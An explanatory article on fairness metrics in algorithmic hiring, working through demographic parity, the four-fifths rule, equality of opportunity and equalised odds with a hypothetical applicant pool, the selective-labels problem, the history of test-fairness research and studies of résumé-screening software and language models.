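# Fairness metrics in hiring: why they conflict, and how proxies complicate demographic parity

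## How a hiring score is made and how its errors are counted

Fairness metrics in hiring are statistics that compare how a selection procedure treats groups of applicants who share a legally protected characteristic, such as race or sex. Some metrics compare how often members of each group pass. Others compare how often the procedure makes mistakes about them, or what a given score implies about the person who received it. Researchers have known since the 1970s that these metrics tend to disagree when a larger share of one group would do the job well. Features that carry information about group membership without naming it, above all the way people write and speak, further complicate the comparisons.

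All of these metrics are calculated from a few counts, which are easiest to understand by following one application from upload to decision.

### From a résumé to a decision

*Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) divides hiring into sourcing (building a pool of candidates), screening, interviewing and selection. Scoring software is used mostly for screening, where there are the most applicants. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) studied 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. About 200 people applied for each opening. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants at the résumé stage, and 90% of the interviews that followed ended without a hire.

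Suppose one of those 200 people uploads her résumé. A conventional statistical model needs numbers, so the software first turns the text into features, which are measured properties of the applicant. Li and colleagues' features include the type of degree, whether the university ranks in the top 50, and whether the applicant has worked at a Fortune 500 company. This conversion loses some detail that a recruiter would see, such as whether the applicant attended the University of Wisconsin or the University of Michigan, because the model receives only a band of rankings.

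A formula then combines the features into a score. A computer has fitted the formula's weights to past cases, each consisting of an earlier applicant's features and a recorded outcome, called the label. Li and colleagues' label was whether an interviewed applicant received and accepted an offer, so the score estimates a new applicant's chance of being hired if interviewed.

The employer turns scores into decisions by setting a threshold, and applicants who score above it go forward. Taking the top ten applicants also sets a threshold, but one that changes with each pool. A lower threshold lets through more people who would do the job well, and also more who would not.

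General-purpose language models, the systems behind chatbots, can now do several of these steps at once. The employer supplies the job advertisement and the résumé as text and asks for a judgement. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested six forms of judgement, including a yes or no, a numerical score, a rubric with one entry per qualification, and a ranking of several candidates. Across 210 résumés, 14 job roles and four models, numerical scores generally tracked differences in qualification better than pass-or-fail answers did, and comparisons between candidates changed with the order of the résumés. The prompt in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tells the model to act as a hiring manager and to answer with one word, yes or no. That answer combines the score and the threshold, so an employer who receives only that word has no threshold to adjust.

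*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment systems, reports that scoring candidates one at a time takes little compute but is poorly calibrated across candidates, so a 7 for one applicant may not mean the same as a 7 for the next.

It is hard to establish how many employers work this way. In a December 2025 survey for *The State of AI in HR 2026* by SHRM, the American association of human-resources professionals, about 39% of respondents had AI in their HR function and 27% reported it in recruiting, where its uses include parsing résumés and matching candidates to jobs. Some other figures are much higher, partly because definitions differ. Li and colleagues cite a 2021 survey in which 94% of employers used some automated tool to filter or rank candidates, which could include a simple filter on minimum requirements. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume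 Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) suspect that many smaller companies and government agencies use language models without customizing them, and add that business secrecy makes reliable statistics unavailable.

### The table of errors

An applicant counts as qualified if she would do the job well. A group's base rate is the share of its applicants who are qualified. In formulas, $Y=1$ means that an applicant is qualified and $A$ is the applicant's group, so the base rate of group B is $P(Y=1 \mid A=b)$, the probability that an applicant from group B is qualified.

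In a hypothetical pool, groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants. Group A has 500 qualified applicants and group B has 300. A screening rule selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified, selected (true positives) | 400 | 240 |
| Qualified, rejected (false negatives) | 100 | 60 |
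| Unqualified, selected (false positives) | 100 | 140 |
| Unqualified, rejected (true negatives) | 400 | 560 |
| Selected in total | 500 | 380 |
| **Base rate** | 50% | 30% |
| **True positive rate** | 80% | 80% |
| **False positive rate** | 20% | 20% |
| **Selection rate** | 50% | 38% |
| **Share of selected who are qualified** | 80% | 63% |

The percentages have different denominators. The true positive rate is the share of *qualified* applicants whom the rule selects (400 of 500 in group A, 240 of 300 in group B). The false positive rate is the share of *unqualified* applicants whom it selects. The selection rate is the share of all applicants whom it selects. The last row gives the positive predictive value, which is the share of selected applicants who are qualified.

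Write $p$ for a group's base rate, TPR for its true positive rate and FPR for its false positive rate. Then

$$\text{selection rate} = \text{TPR}\cdot p + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-p),$$

$$\text{share of selected who are qualified} = \frac{\text{TPR}\cdot p}{\text{selection rate}}.$$

For group B the first line gives $0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7 = 0.38$, and the second gives $0.24/0.38 \approx 0.63$. The chance of selection is the same in both groups for qualified people (80%) and for unqualified people (20%). The two bottom rows differ between the groups only because the groups have different proportions of qualified applicants. The rule selects 20% of the 700 unqualified applicants in group B and 20% of the 500 in group A.

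Overall accuracy does not reveal these differences, because the rule is right about 800 of 1,000 applicants in each group. An auditor who compares accuracy, or the two error rates, will correctly find no difference between the groups. A group B applicant who compares selection rates will, also correctly, find a difference (38% for group B against 50% for group A). So will a manager who compares the share of selected applicants who turn out to be unsuitable, which is 37% for group B and 20% for group A.

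### What "qualified" measures

The table can be filled in only if someone knows which applicants are qualified, and in practice nobody does. An employer learns how well people perform by employing them, so the outcomes for the 500 rejected applicants in group A and the 620 in group B remain unknown. This is usually called the selective labels problem.

A firm that sees outcomes only for the people it hires can calculate some rows of the table but not others. Suppose it hires everyone the rule selects. It will learn in time that 400 of the 500 people hired from group A and 240 of the 380 from group B do well, which gives the bottom row. It cannot calculate the true positive rate, because that requires knowing how many of the people it rejected were qualified. If none of group A's rejected applicants was qualified, the true positive rate was 100%. If all of them were, it was 400 out of 900,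 or 44%. For group B the possible range is 28% to 100%. The table shows equal error rates for the two groups, but the firm cannot establish this from its own data.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes the recorded outcome as $Y = Z\,Y^*$, where $Y^*$ is the true outcome and $Z$ is 1 for people the decision maker selected and 0 for everyone else. A rejected applicant is therefore recorded as zero, however well she would have done. The problem is worse when the decision maker knew something that the data do not contain, such as how an interview went. In that case the paper derives ranges. A single figure requires assuming that, among people with the same recorded features, selection was unrelated to the outcome, and that every kind of applicant had some chance of being selected.

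Li and colleagues had hiring outcomes for only about one applicant in twenty, so they used three methods to deal with the missing data. First, they compared scores with outcomes among interviewed applicants only. Second, they reweighted the interviewed applicants to represent rejected applicants with similar features. Third, they used the company's random assignment of applications to recruiters, some of whom were stricter than others. If strict recruiters had been detecting hidden merit, the applicants they selected for interview should have done better there, but they did not. All three methods indicated that a model would outperform the recruiters. By the reweighting method, 32% of the applicants picked by a conventional model would be hired, compared with 10% of those picked by recruiters.

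The same conventional model would have cut the share of Black and Hispanic applicants among interviewees from 9.4% to 4.2%. Li and colleagues also built a second model, which gave extra credit to applicants whose prospects were most uncertain, because interviewing them would teach the firm something. Of the applicants it picked, 27% would have been hired and 24.3% were Black or Hispanic. Both models used the same label but differed in how they treated kinds of applicants the firm had seldom interviewed.

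The label may also be a poor measure of quality. Li and colleagues define quality as the likelihood that the company hires the person, because they had performance ratings for only a small subset of workers. A model built this way predicts the firm's own decisions. Other labels are more closely related to the work. Raghavan and colleagues reviewed 18 vendors of screening assessments and found eight that built them on data about a client's past and current employees. Vendors generally let the client choose the outcome to predict, such as performance reviews, sales or length of stay. Reviews are a supervisor's opinion, and Raghavan and colleagues point to evidence that such evaluations can be biased against minorities. They doubt that anyone could define an objective measure of a good employee, let alone collect data on it.

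Label bias occurs when the recorded label departs from the true outcome by different amounts in different groups. Suppose group B in the pool above really contains 500 people who would do the job well, the same as group A, but the firm's records wrongly mark 200 of them as poor performers. The recorded base rate is then 30%, as in the table. If the rule selects those 200 people at the same 20% rate as everyone else marked unqualified, it selects 40 of them. In total, it selects 280 of the 500 truly qualified people in group B, or 56%, against 80% in group A. Every entry in the table stays the same, including the equal true positive rates.

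Prejudice in past hiring can push a group's predicted performance down or up. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) describes a manager who feels threatened by very competent women and hires only women who interviewed badly. A model trained on those hires underestimates women in general. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) describes a manager who demands more of Black applicants than of white ones. The Black employees who are hired are unusually strong in ways the data do not record, so a model trained on them predicts *higher* productivity for Black applicants. Telling which way the labels are skewed therefore requires knowing how the bias worked, not just that it existed.

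A base rate describes a recorded label in one pool of applicants, not the abilities of a population. At the company that Li and colleagues studied, Black and Hispanic candidates made up 13% of applications and under 5% of hires. With "hired" as the label, their base rate was at most about 35% of everyone else's. That figure depends on who chose to apply, what recruiters did with the résumés, and how the interviews went. It would be different at another firm, or at the same firm with a different label.

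Castleman and colleagues avoid the problem by creating their own ground truth. They write a résumé that meets a job's requirements, then make a stronger version by adding preferred qualifications and a weaker one by deleting required ones, so they know the right order in advance. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, chose the better résumé in 96% of such pairs, and many of the other models they tested scored below 95%. This is a clean test of whether a model can read a résumé, but it doesn't measure how the applicant would perform on the job, and constructed pairs can't supply a base rate.

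### From employment tests to COMPAS

Arguments over these counts are older than machine learning. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and the tests that employers and colleges used came under scrutiny at once. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the research that resulted. The psychologist Robert Guion wrote in 1966 that discrimination is unfair when people with equal chances of success on the job have unequal chances of getting it, but he conceded that nobody can observe a person's chance of success. T. Anne Cleary, who worked for the Educational Testing Service, proposed a measurable definition, under which a test is biased if predictions made with the same formula for everyone are consistently too high or too low for some group. She compared admission-test scores with grades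 at three state-supported colleges and found little sign of bias.

Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that such work treated the outcome as "a perfectly relevant, reliable and unbiased measure", which is the label problem again. He also judged fairness by how a test is used rather than by the test itself. He required the number of people selected, divided by the number qualified, to be the same in every group. In the pool above, that ratio is 500/500 = 1 for group A and 380/300 ≈ 1.27 for group B, so by this standard the rule selects too many people from group B, even though group B has the lower selection rate. Nancy Cole proposed in 1973 that true positive rates should match across groups, and the rule meets her condition. Robert Linn described, without endorsing it, the condition that selected people should be equally likely to be qualified whichever group they belong to. The rule fails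 this condition because 80% of those selected from group A are qualified, compared with 63% from group B.

Richard Darlington had already restated several of these ideas as correlations in 1971. He proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's criteria conflict unless the test predicts perfectly or the outcome is unrelated to group membership. By 1976 the subject filled a whole issue of the *Journal of Educational Measurement*, in which Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick considered equal true positive rates and equal true negative rates together. They thought group parity was unworkable and wanted institutions to state what they valued and maximise that. Research on formal criteria then mostly stopped. In 2001 Cole called the results "ultimately disappointing". Hutchinson and Mitchell attributed the collapse to competing definitions and a lack of guidance on when one should take priority over another.

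The argument resumed in May 2016 over COMPAS, a Northpointe product that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Courts used the scores in deciding whom to release before trial. The news organisation ProPublica obtained records from Broward County, Florida, and reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk score. Northpointe replied that ProPublica had picked the wrong measure, and that among defendants with high-risk scores, about the same share of each race reoffended. Raghavan (2024) recounts in *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* that the two sides hardly disagreed about the data.

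Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reexamined 6,150 of the Broward County records and found both patterns. The recorded rate of reoffending was 51% among Black defendants and 39% among white defendants, and she traced the clash to that difference in base rates. The label is an imperfect measure of reoffending because it records new arrests, which depend on the police as well as on the defendant. Raghavan's article extends the result to employment, where the arithmetic is the same but a different error harms the person being scored. In a courtroom, a "positive" is a high-risk score, so a false positive can keep someone in jail who would not have reoffended. In hiring, a "positive" is a selection, so the error that hurts an applicant is a false negative, the rejection of someone who would have done the job well.

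## Demographic parity: equal selection rates

A group B applicant who objects that the rule in the hypothetical pool selects 38% of her group and 50% of group A is applying a criterion called demographic parity. A procedure satisfies it by selecting the same share of every group. With $\hat Y = 1$ for a selection, the condition is

$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = a) = P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = b).$$

Many papers call this statistical parity, or independence, because knowing an applicant's group then doesn't help predict the decision. The shortlist therefore has the same mix of groups as the applicant pool.

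Hardly any real procedure selects groups at exactly equal rates, so people measure the gap as a difference or a ratio. In the pool, the difference is 12 percentage points and the impact ratio is 38/50 = 0.76. The two measures can give very different impressions when selection is rare, as it was at the company Li and colleagues studied. If a recruiter advances 5% of one group and 3% of another, the difference is only 2 points, which seems negligible, but the ratio is 0.60. The ratio of the rejection rates (95% to 97%) is 0.98.

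### The four-fifths rule

The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, and its conventional cut-off is 0.8, or four-fifths. The EEOC (2024), the US agency that enforces the law against employment discrimination, has had this cut-off in its guidelines since 1978. Under the guidelines, a ratio below it is generally treated as evidence of "adverse impact", their term for a selection procedure that disadvantages a group. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind the guidelines has gone to the White House.

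The rule in the pool fails, at 0.76, even though it makes errors at the same rates in both groups. A perfect predictor, which selects every qualified applicant and nobody else, takes 50% of group A and 30% of group B. Its ratio is 0.60, so it fails by more. When the true and false positive rates are the same in both groups, subtracting one selection rate from the other gives

$$\text{gap} = (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,(p_A - p_B).$$

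The rule's gap in selection rates is $(0.8 - 0.2)(0.5 - 0.3) = 0.12$. For the perfect predictor, the first bracket is 1, so the gap is 0.20, the full difference in base rates. For a lottery, the first bracket is zero, so there is no gap. When the groups have different base rates but the same error rates, a better-informed rule produces a larger gap. The perfect predictor would pass the four-fifths rule only if group B had at least 400 qualified applicants instead of 300.

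The ratio is also unreliable in small samples. If an opening has 100 applicants from each group and a recruiter selects every applicant with the same 5% probability, one group's selection rate will fall below four-fifths of the other's about 70% of the time by chance. Five selections from one group and four from the other give a ratio of exactly 0.8, which passes, but one more selection from the first group lowers it to 0.67, which fails. In the pool, where each group has 1,000 applicants, the 12-point gap is more than five standard errors wide, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

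Large samples create the opposite problem. Selection rates of 50% and 44% in two groups of 1,000 give a ratio of 0.88, which passes, yet a gap that wide would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Under the guidelines, a smaller difference may still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may look at results over a longer period or at the same procedure in similar circumstances elsewhere.

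### What parity costs with perfect knowledge

Suppose an employer knows exactly who is qualified. Without a parity requirement, it would select all 800 qualified people, 500 from group A and 300 from group B. To reach parity with the same number of places, it has to take 400 from each group, which means rejecting 100 qualified applicants in group A and selecting 100 unqualified ones in group B.

The employer could choose another common rate:

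| Share selected from each group | Qualified applicants refused in group A | Unqualified applicants selected in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 200 | 0 |
| 40% | 100 | 100 |
| 50% | 0 | 200 |

At any common selection rate between 30% and 50%, the mistakes add up to 200, which is the 20-point difference in base rates applied to 1,000 people. At 30%, the mistakes harm qualified people in group A, who are rejected, while at 50% they harm the employer and the coworkers of the 200 unqualified people selected. Meeting only the four-fifths rule halves the number of mistakes, because the employer can select 50% of group A and 40% of group B, which admits 100 unqualified people and rejects no qualified ones.

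All of this assumes that the employer has room for every qualified applicant, which is usually not true in hiring. With only 200 places, the employer could reach parity by hiring 100 qualified people from each group, without hiring anyone unqualified. A qualified applicant would then have a one-in-three chance in group B but a one-in-five chance in group A, so qualified applicants in group A could reasonably object. An employer who wants the best people might also have to pass over some stronger candidates. But this loss is much smaller than the one in the table, and a job that attracts hundreds of applicants for a few places is closer to this case.

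### Careless selection and the perfect predictor

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, argued that a procedure can satisfy parity and still be blatantly unfair to individuals. They had heard of firms that, knowing auditors would count their interviews with minority candidates, held enough of them but took less care to invite the strongest candidates. In the pool, an employer could pick 400 qualified people from group A and 400 people at random from group B. The impact ratio would be a perfect 1.0, but only about 120 of the 400 from group B would be qualified, and the other 280 would do badly.

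The damage would then spread to any model trained on the resulting hires, because its data would show that everyone from group A succeeded and only 30% of group B did. *Machine learning fairness notions*, a 2020 survey, calls this weakness of parity "laziness" and adds that an employer could hire this way on purpose to build a bad track record for a group. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) points out that the same thing happens without malice when the training data contain few people from one group, because the model then has little basis for telling the good candidates in that group from the rest.

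This is a strong argument against treating parity as *sufficient*. It is a weaker argument against requiring it along with something else, and Dwork and colleagues worked out what the something else might be. Their own criterion is that similar applicants should receive similar treatment. Someone specifies a distance $d(x,y)$ between 0 and 1, which states how different two applicants are for the purposes of the job, and the procedure, which may involve chance, must satisfy

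$$|P(\text{select } x) - P(\text{select } y)| \le d(x,y).$$

They proved that the largest gap in selection rates compatible with this condition equals the "earthmover distance" between the groups, which is the least shifting (share of people times distance moved) needed to make one group's distribution match the other's. If qualified and unqualified applicants are at distance 1, and applicants within each category are at distance 0, matching the groups means moving 20% of group B a distance of 1. The largest possible gap is therefore 0.20, the same as the perfect predictor's. Treating similar applicants similarly guarantees parity only if the groups' distributions already match.

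For groups that differ, Dwork and colleagues suggested requiring parity and relaxing the rule that similar applicants be treated similarly, so that it applies strictly within each group but not between groups. Their method matches each applicant from group B with counterparts in group A, keeping the total distance between matches as small as possible, and gives the applicant the same treatment as those counterparts. A crude version selects the top 40% by score in each group. This avoids choosing at random within group B, provided the score is informative about its members. If the model was trained on data from very few people in that group, ranking them by score may be little better than choosing at random.

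Hardt and colleagues' other objection is that parity forbids the perfect predictor, as the ratio of 0.60 showed. They thought such a predictor could "hardly be considered discriminatory", since it reproduces what actually happens. Their example was a lender predicting who will default. The argument is persuasive if $Y$ is the actual outcome, and a missed loan payment is fairly close to that. A supervisor's rating is less close, and a record of whether the firm made an offer is less close than a rating. An employer who describes a model as nearly perfect usually means that it agrees with the firm's ratings or its past offers.

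### The case for parity

An auditor can check demographic parity using only the decisions and the applicants' groups, without data on job performance. The selective labels problem, which keeps an employer from calculating its true positive rate, does not affect its selection rates. A prejudiced supervisor also cannot distort them by writing unfair reviews.

That advantage applies to the test, not to the score. Equalising selection rates changes how many people are selected from each group, but not how the model ranks them within the group. *A Framework for Fairer Machine Learning in Organizations* (Morse, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2020) describes Amazon's abandoned recruiting model, which learned from ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and marked down applicants from all-women's colleges. Amazon could have lowered the threshold for women until the selection rates matched, but graduates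 of women's colleges would still have ranked behind other women for no good reason.

The other part of the case for demographic parity concerns what a recorded gap means. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016), Friedler and colleagues separated the qualities an employer wants to judge (the "construct space") from the features it can record (the "observed space"). Nobody can inspect the construct space, so every claim about fairness rests on an assumption about how the two are related. One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the records distort the truth by at most a small amount. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives an exact version of another, "we're all equal", in which all groups are identical in the construct space. If that is true of the people in the pool, a perfect predictor of true qualification would select an equal share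 of each group, and the objection about the perfect predictor no longer applies.

When recorded outcomes differ between groups, these two assumptions contradict each other, as *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) notes. Both may also be wrong. Suppose group B's recorded base rate is 30% and its true one is 40%, against 50% in group A. Perfect selection would give a ratio of 0.80, so parity (a ratio of 1) would overcorrect and trusting the records (0.60) would undercorrect. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) describes the question as one about the *extent* to which each assumption holds. That seems right, but the employer's data can't show what that extent is.

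Even if the groups are equally qualified, parity may select the right number of people without selecting the right individuals. In the earlier case of label bias, group B has 500 qualified applicants, but the firm's records wrongly mark 200 of them as poor performers. Parity at 50% requires 500 selections from group B, so the employer takes the 300 with good records and needs 200 more from the remaining 700. If the errors are random and nothing else distinguishes those 700 people, about 57 of the 200 it picks will be qualified. If supervisors instead marked everyone in group B down by the same amount, the order within the group is intact, and the next 200 in line are exactly the people the records missed.

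"Equal" is also ambiguous. It may mean that applicants from both groups would do the job equally well today and the records are wrong. Parity then corrects a mistake, and an employer who can identify the overlooked people gains by it. Or it may mean that both groups had equal potential, but one had less chance to develop it. Dwork and colleagues give this as one philosophy behind affirmative action, under which the strongest members of a disadvantaged group should count as similar to the strongest members of the other, whatever their present measurements. In that case the gap in present performance is real, and parity requires the employer to bear the burden of a disadvantage it may not have caused. People can reasonably defend that requirement, but who should bear the burden is a moral question that more accurate labels would not settle.

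Even if two populations are equally qualified, the people who apply from each may not be. Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025), in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, cite earlier research that women are less likely to apply for jobs in male-dominated fields because they anticipate discrimination. If the women who do apply are stronger than the average male applicant, equal selection rates would disadvantage them.

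### From the shortlist to the hire

Parasurama and Ipeirotis then tested how parity at the shortlist affects whom a firm hires. Their data came from the applicant-tracking systems of eight US technology companies and covered about 799,000 applicants, 40% of them women, for 3,608 jobs. A typical job drew 233 applicants, of whom about 36 passed the initial screening, 7 got beyond the first interview and 2 received offers.

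The records held only yes-or-no decisions, so the researchers trained two language models on résumés and job descriptions. The first predicted whether a recruiter would shortlist an applicant, and the second predicted whether a hiring manager would advance the applicant after the first interview. Because managers had seen only shortlisted applicants, the researchers trained the second model with extra weight on those who had been unlikely to be shortlisted. In the simulation, a screening program shortlisted the applicants with the highest scores from the first model, subject to the fairness constraint being tested. A simulated manager then chose the applicants on that list with the highest scores from the second model, without regard to sex.

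Requiring equal selection rates lowered the share of women among the people chosen at the end, compared with no constraint, because it removed an advantage women already had. The firms' recruiters had been shortlisting women slightly more often than men. A man was about 1.3 percentage points less likely to be shortlisted than a woman with similar experience, education and fit with the job. (A note beneath that estimate reverses the direction, but the coefficient and the main text agree.) Parity would have the same effect in any firm where the group the employer hopes to recruit already has the higher selection rate.

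People often confuse demographic parity with requiring equal *numbers* of men and women on the shortlist. In jobs where women were a minority of applicants, they made up 31% of the pool on average, so an evenly split shortlist selects women at about 2.2 times the rate of men, which gives men an impact ratio of 0.45. The equal-numbers policy did help, but less than its designers might expect. By the researchers' estimate, women fell from 50% of the shortlist to 41% of the finalists. In engineering and technical jobs, where women were 23% of applicants, they were 36% of the finalists.

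That estimate does not require the manager to be biased. Suppose 700 men and 300 women apply, with identical distributions of scores, and the software shortlists the top 100 of each. The shortlist contains the top 14% of men and the top third of women. If the manager's ranking agrees perfectly with the software's and she hires 20 people, she hires the top 2% of the original pool, which is 14 men and 6 women. She would have hired the same people with no constraint. If her ranking is unrelated to the software's, she hires ten of each on average. The more closely the two rankings agree, the more of the shortlist's gender balance is lost when she hires.

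The correlation between the two scores averaged 0.43 in the data. It was higher in finance (0.49) and engineering (0.45) than in legal and public-relations jobs (0.35), perhaps because technical skills are easier to judge from a résumé. Across 254 job postings, women's share of finalists under the equal-numbers policy tended to fall as the correlation rose, though the fitted curve flattens at a correlation of about 0.58.

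Equal selection rates can become unequal later in the same way. Suppose the all-knowing employer shortlists 40% of each group in the pool, and an interviewer then correctly rejects the 100 unqualified people from group B. The firm hires 400 people from group A and 300 from group B. The impact ratio falls from 1.0 at the shortlist to 0.75 at the end, which is better than the 0.60 without parity but still below four-fifths. Someone who saw only the interview results might well accuse the interviewer of bias, and Parasurama and Ipeirotis warn of that misreading.

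As a remedy, they propose building the shortlist from men and women whom the *manager* is likely to rate similarly. Of the seven screening methods they simulated, this one produced the highest share of women among the hires, with little loss of quality. The quality result is less certain than the diversity result because the firms' data did not include job performance, so the researchers had to generate the quality scores artificially. They also assumed that managers would not change their behaviour if they learned how the shortlist was made.

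A firm that wants parity in its hires therefore has to measure the whole process. Selection rates multiply from stage to stage, and so do the ratios between two groups. Three stages that each pass group B at 0.9 times group A's rate satisfy the four-fifths rule individually, but their combined ratio is 0.73, which fails. Under the EEOC's guidelines, the agencies usually use their enforcement discretion to examine separate stages only if the whole process shows adverse impact. A screening program with a ratio of 0.6 can therefore escape examination if later interviews pass group B at 1.5 times group A's rate, since the combined ratio is 0.9.

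## Equality of opportunity and equalised odds

The rule in the hypothetical pool fails the four-fifths test, yet it selects 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones in both groups. Hardt and colleagues built two criteria on comparisons of this kind. A procedure satisfies *equality of opportunity* if qualified applicants have the same chance of selection whichever group they belong to:

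$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid Y = 1, A = a) = P(\hat Y = 1 \mid Y = 1, A = b).$$

It satisfies *equalised odds* if this holds for unqualified applicants too:

$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid Y = y, A = a) = P(\hat Y = 1 \mid Y = y, A = b) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1.$$

Equality of opportunity means equal true positive rates across groups. Equalised odds also requires equal false positive rates, so someone who knows whether an applicant is qualified learns nothing more about the decision by learning her group.

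Equality of opportunity is the condition Nancy Cole proposed in 1973. Hardt and colleagues added a way to alter almost any existing score to meet either equality of opportunity or equalised odds, and two reasons for preferring these conditions to demographic parity.

One argument for these metrics is that a perfect predictor satisfies them. It selects 100% of qualified applicants and 0% of unqualified ones in every group, whatever the base rates, so the metrics never prevent an employer from using a perfectly accurate predictor. Another is that they shift the burden of poor predictions from applicants to the employer. Suppose a score is nearly useless for group B because the training data included few of its members. With one threshold for everyone, the employer may reject many qualified people in group B because it can't tell them from the rest. Equality of opportunity requires the employer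 to lower group B's threshold until its qualified members have the same chance of selection as group A's. The employer then also selects more unqualified people, but unlike the applicants, it can reduce these errors by collecting better information.

### Correcting a score

The correction changes only how the employer turns scores into decisions, not the model itself. In the same pool, group A has 500 qualified and 500 unqualified applicants, and group B has 300 qualified and 700 unqualified. Suppose a new model gives every applicant a score from 1 to 5 and is less informative about group B. The employer first calculates both error rates for each group at each possible threshold.

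| Select scores of | Group A: true positive rate | Group A: false positive rate | Group B: true positive rate | Group B: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 only | 52% | 4% | 25% | 5% |
| 4 or more | 60% | 8% | 40% | 10% |
| 3 or more | 80% | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| 2 or more | 95% | 50% | 80% | 40% |

An ROC curve plots a group's true positive rate on the vertical axis against its false positive rate on the horizontal axis as the threshold changes. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the threshold is so high that nobody passes, to the top right, where everybody does. A higher curve means better predictions, and selecting people by lottery gives a diagonal line. Group A's curve is above group B's everywhere between the corners. At a false positive rate of 20%, for example, 80% of the qualified people in group A pass, but only 60% of those in group B do.

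An employer can also reach points that no single threshold gives by choosing between thresholds at random. If it tosses a coin for each applicant in group A and applies a threshold of 3 for heads and 4 for tails, the true positive rate will be 70% and the false positive rate 14%, halfway between the two rows. By mixing thresholds in other proportions, it can reach any point between the diagonal and the curve, with straight lines replacing any parts of the curve that dip inward. It would need a better score to reach points above that boundary.

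For equality of opportunity, the two groups need points at the same *height*. Both curves climb from 0% to 100%, so a horizontal line at any height crosses each of them, and the crossings give one fixed threshold per group. In the table, thresholds of 4 for group A and 3 for group B give true positive rates of 60%. Thresholds of 3 and 2 give 80%. (A score with only five values skips some heights, and an employer aiming for 70% would have to break ties at random. A finely graded score avoids this.)

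Equalised odds is harder to satisfy because the groups need the same point, and two curves may meet only at the corners, where the employer selects everybody or nobody. The shared point therefore has to lie where the two reachable regions overlap. Here the overlap is the whole region under group B's curve, so the best available points are on that curve, and group A has to use a point below its own. For example, a threshold of 3 selects 60% of group B's qualified people and 20% of its unqualified ones. No single threshold gives group A those rates, but the employer can reach them by selecting everyone in group A who scored 5 and giving each of the others a one-in-six chance. That adds 40 of the remaining 240 qualified people and 80 of the remaining 480 unqualified ones, bringing the totals to 300 out of 500 (60%) and 100 out of 500 (20%).

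It remains to choose the cheapest option that meets the condition. If the employer minds both kinds of mistake equally, the options compare as follows:

| | Qualified and unqualified selected, group A | Qualified and unqualified selected, group B | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 3 for everyone | 400 and 100 | 180 and 140 | 460 |
| Equality of opportunity at 60% | 300 and 40 | 180 and 140 | 500 |
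| Equality of opportunity at 80% | 400 and 100 | 240 and 280 | 540 |
| Equalised odds at 60% and 20% | 300 and 100 | 180 and 140 | 560 |

The die is hard to defend to an applicant, because someone in group A who scored 4 has the same one-in-six chance as someone who scored 1. The employer needs it because a threshold that selects 60% of the qualified people in group A selects only 40 unqualified people, and equalised odds requires 100 unqualified people to match group B's false positive rate. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) gives an example in which allowing the rates to differ by up to 5 percentage points removes the need for randomness.

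The method also works on yes-or-no outputs, such as a language model's one-word answer, but the employer can then only override some of the answers at random, with different probabilities for each group. With such outputs, even equality of opportunity will usually require random overrides.

### How good the corrected rule is

Hardt and colleagues proved that correcting a finished score, rather than training a fair model from the start, yields a rule nearly as good as any that meets the same fairness condition, provided the score is close to the best possible one. The best possible score gives each applicant's true probability of being qualified, given the features and the group. The gap between the two scores is measured by $d$, the largest difference in the share of people they pass at the same threshold, across all thresholds and all combinations of group and outcome. If a single mistake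 has a loss of at most 1, the corrected rule's average loss is at most $2\sqrt{2}\,d$, or about $2.8d$, above that of the best rule meeting the condition. Even that best rule may be poor in absolute terms, and Hardt and colleagues recommend the correction only when the decision maker can't improve the features or the data.

Cruz and Hardt compared fairness methods by training 11,000 models on six datasets, five of them from a US census survey, using 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method. Some methods altered the training data and others altered the training process. At every level of permitted inequality, applying group-specific thresholds to the single most accurate model matched or beat everything else they tried. I expect the result to carry over to hiring scores built from conventional features, but they did not test models that read text, such as the language models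 used to screen résumés.

The cost of the constraint itself is a separate matter, and Hardt and colleagues measured it on credit scores. They used 301,536 scores from 2003, ranging from 300 to 850, for people in four racial groups: Asian, Black, Hispanic and white. The outcome was whether someone fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the next 18 to 24 months. They imagined a lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers avoid default, so that one bad loan costs as much as about 4.6 good ones earn. Setting the most profitable threshold for each group separately, with no fairness condition, gave the maximum profit. The lender kept these shares of it under each constraint:

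| Constraint | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Same threshold for every group | 99.3% |
| Equality of opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

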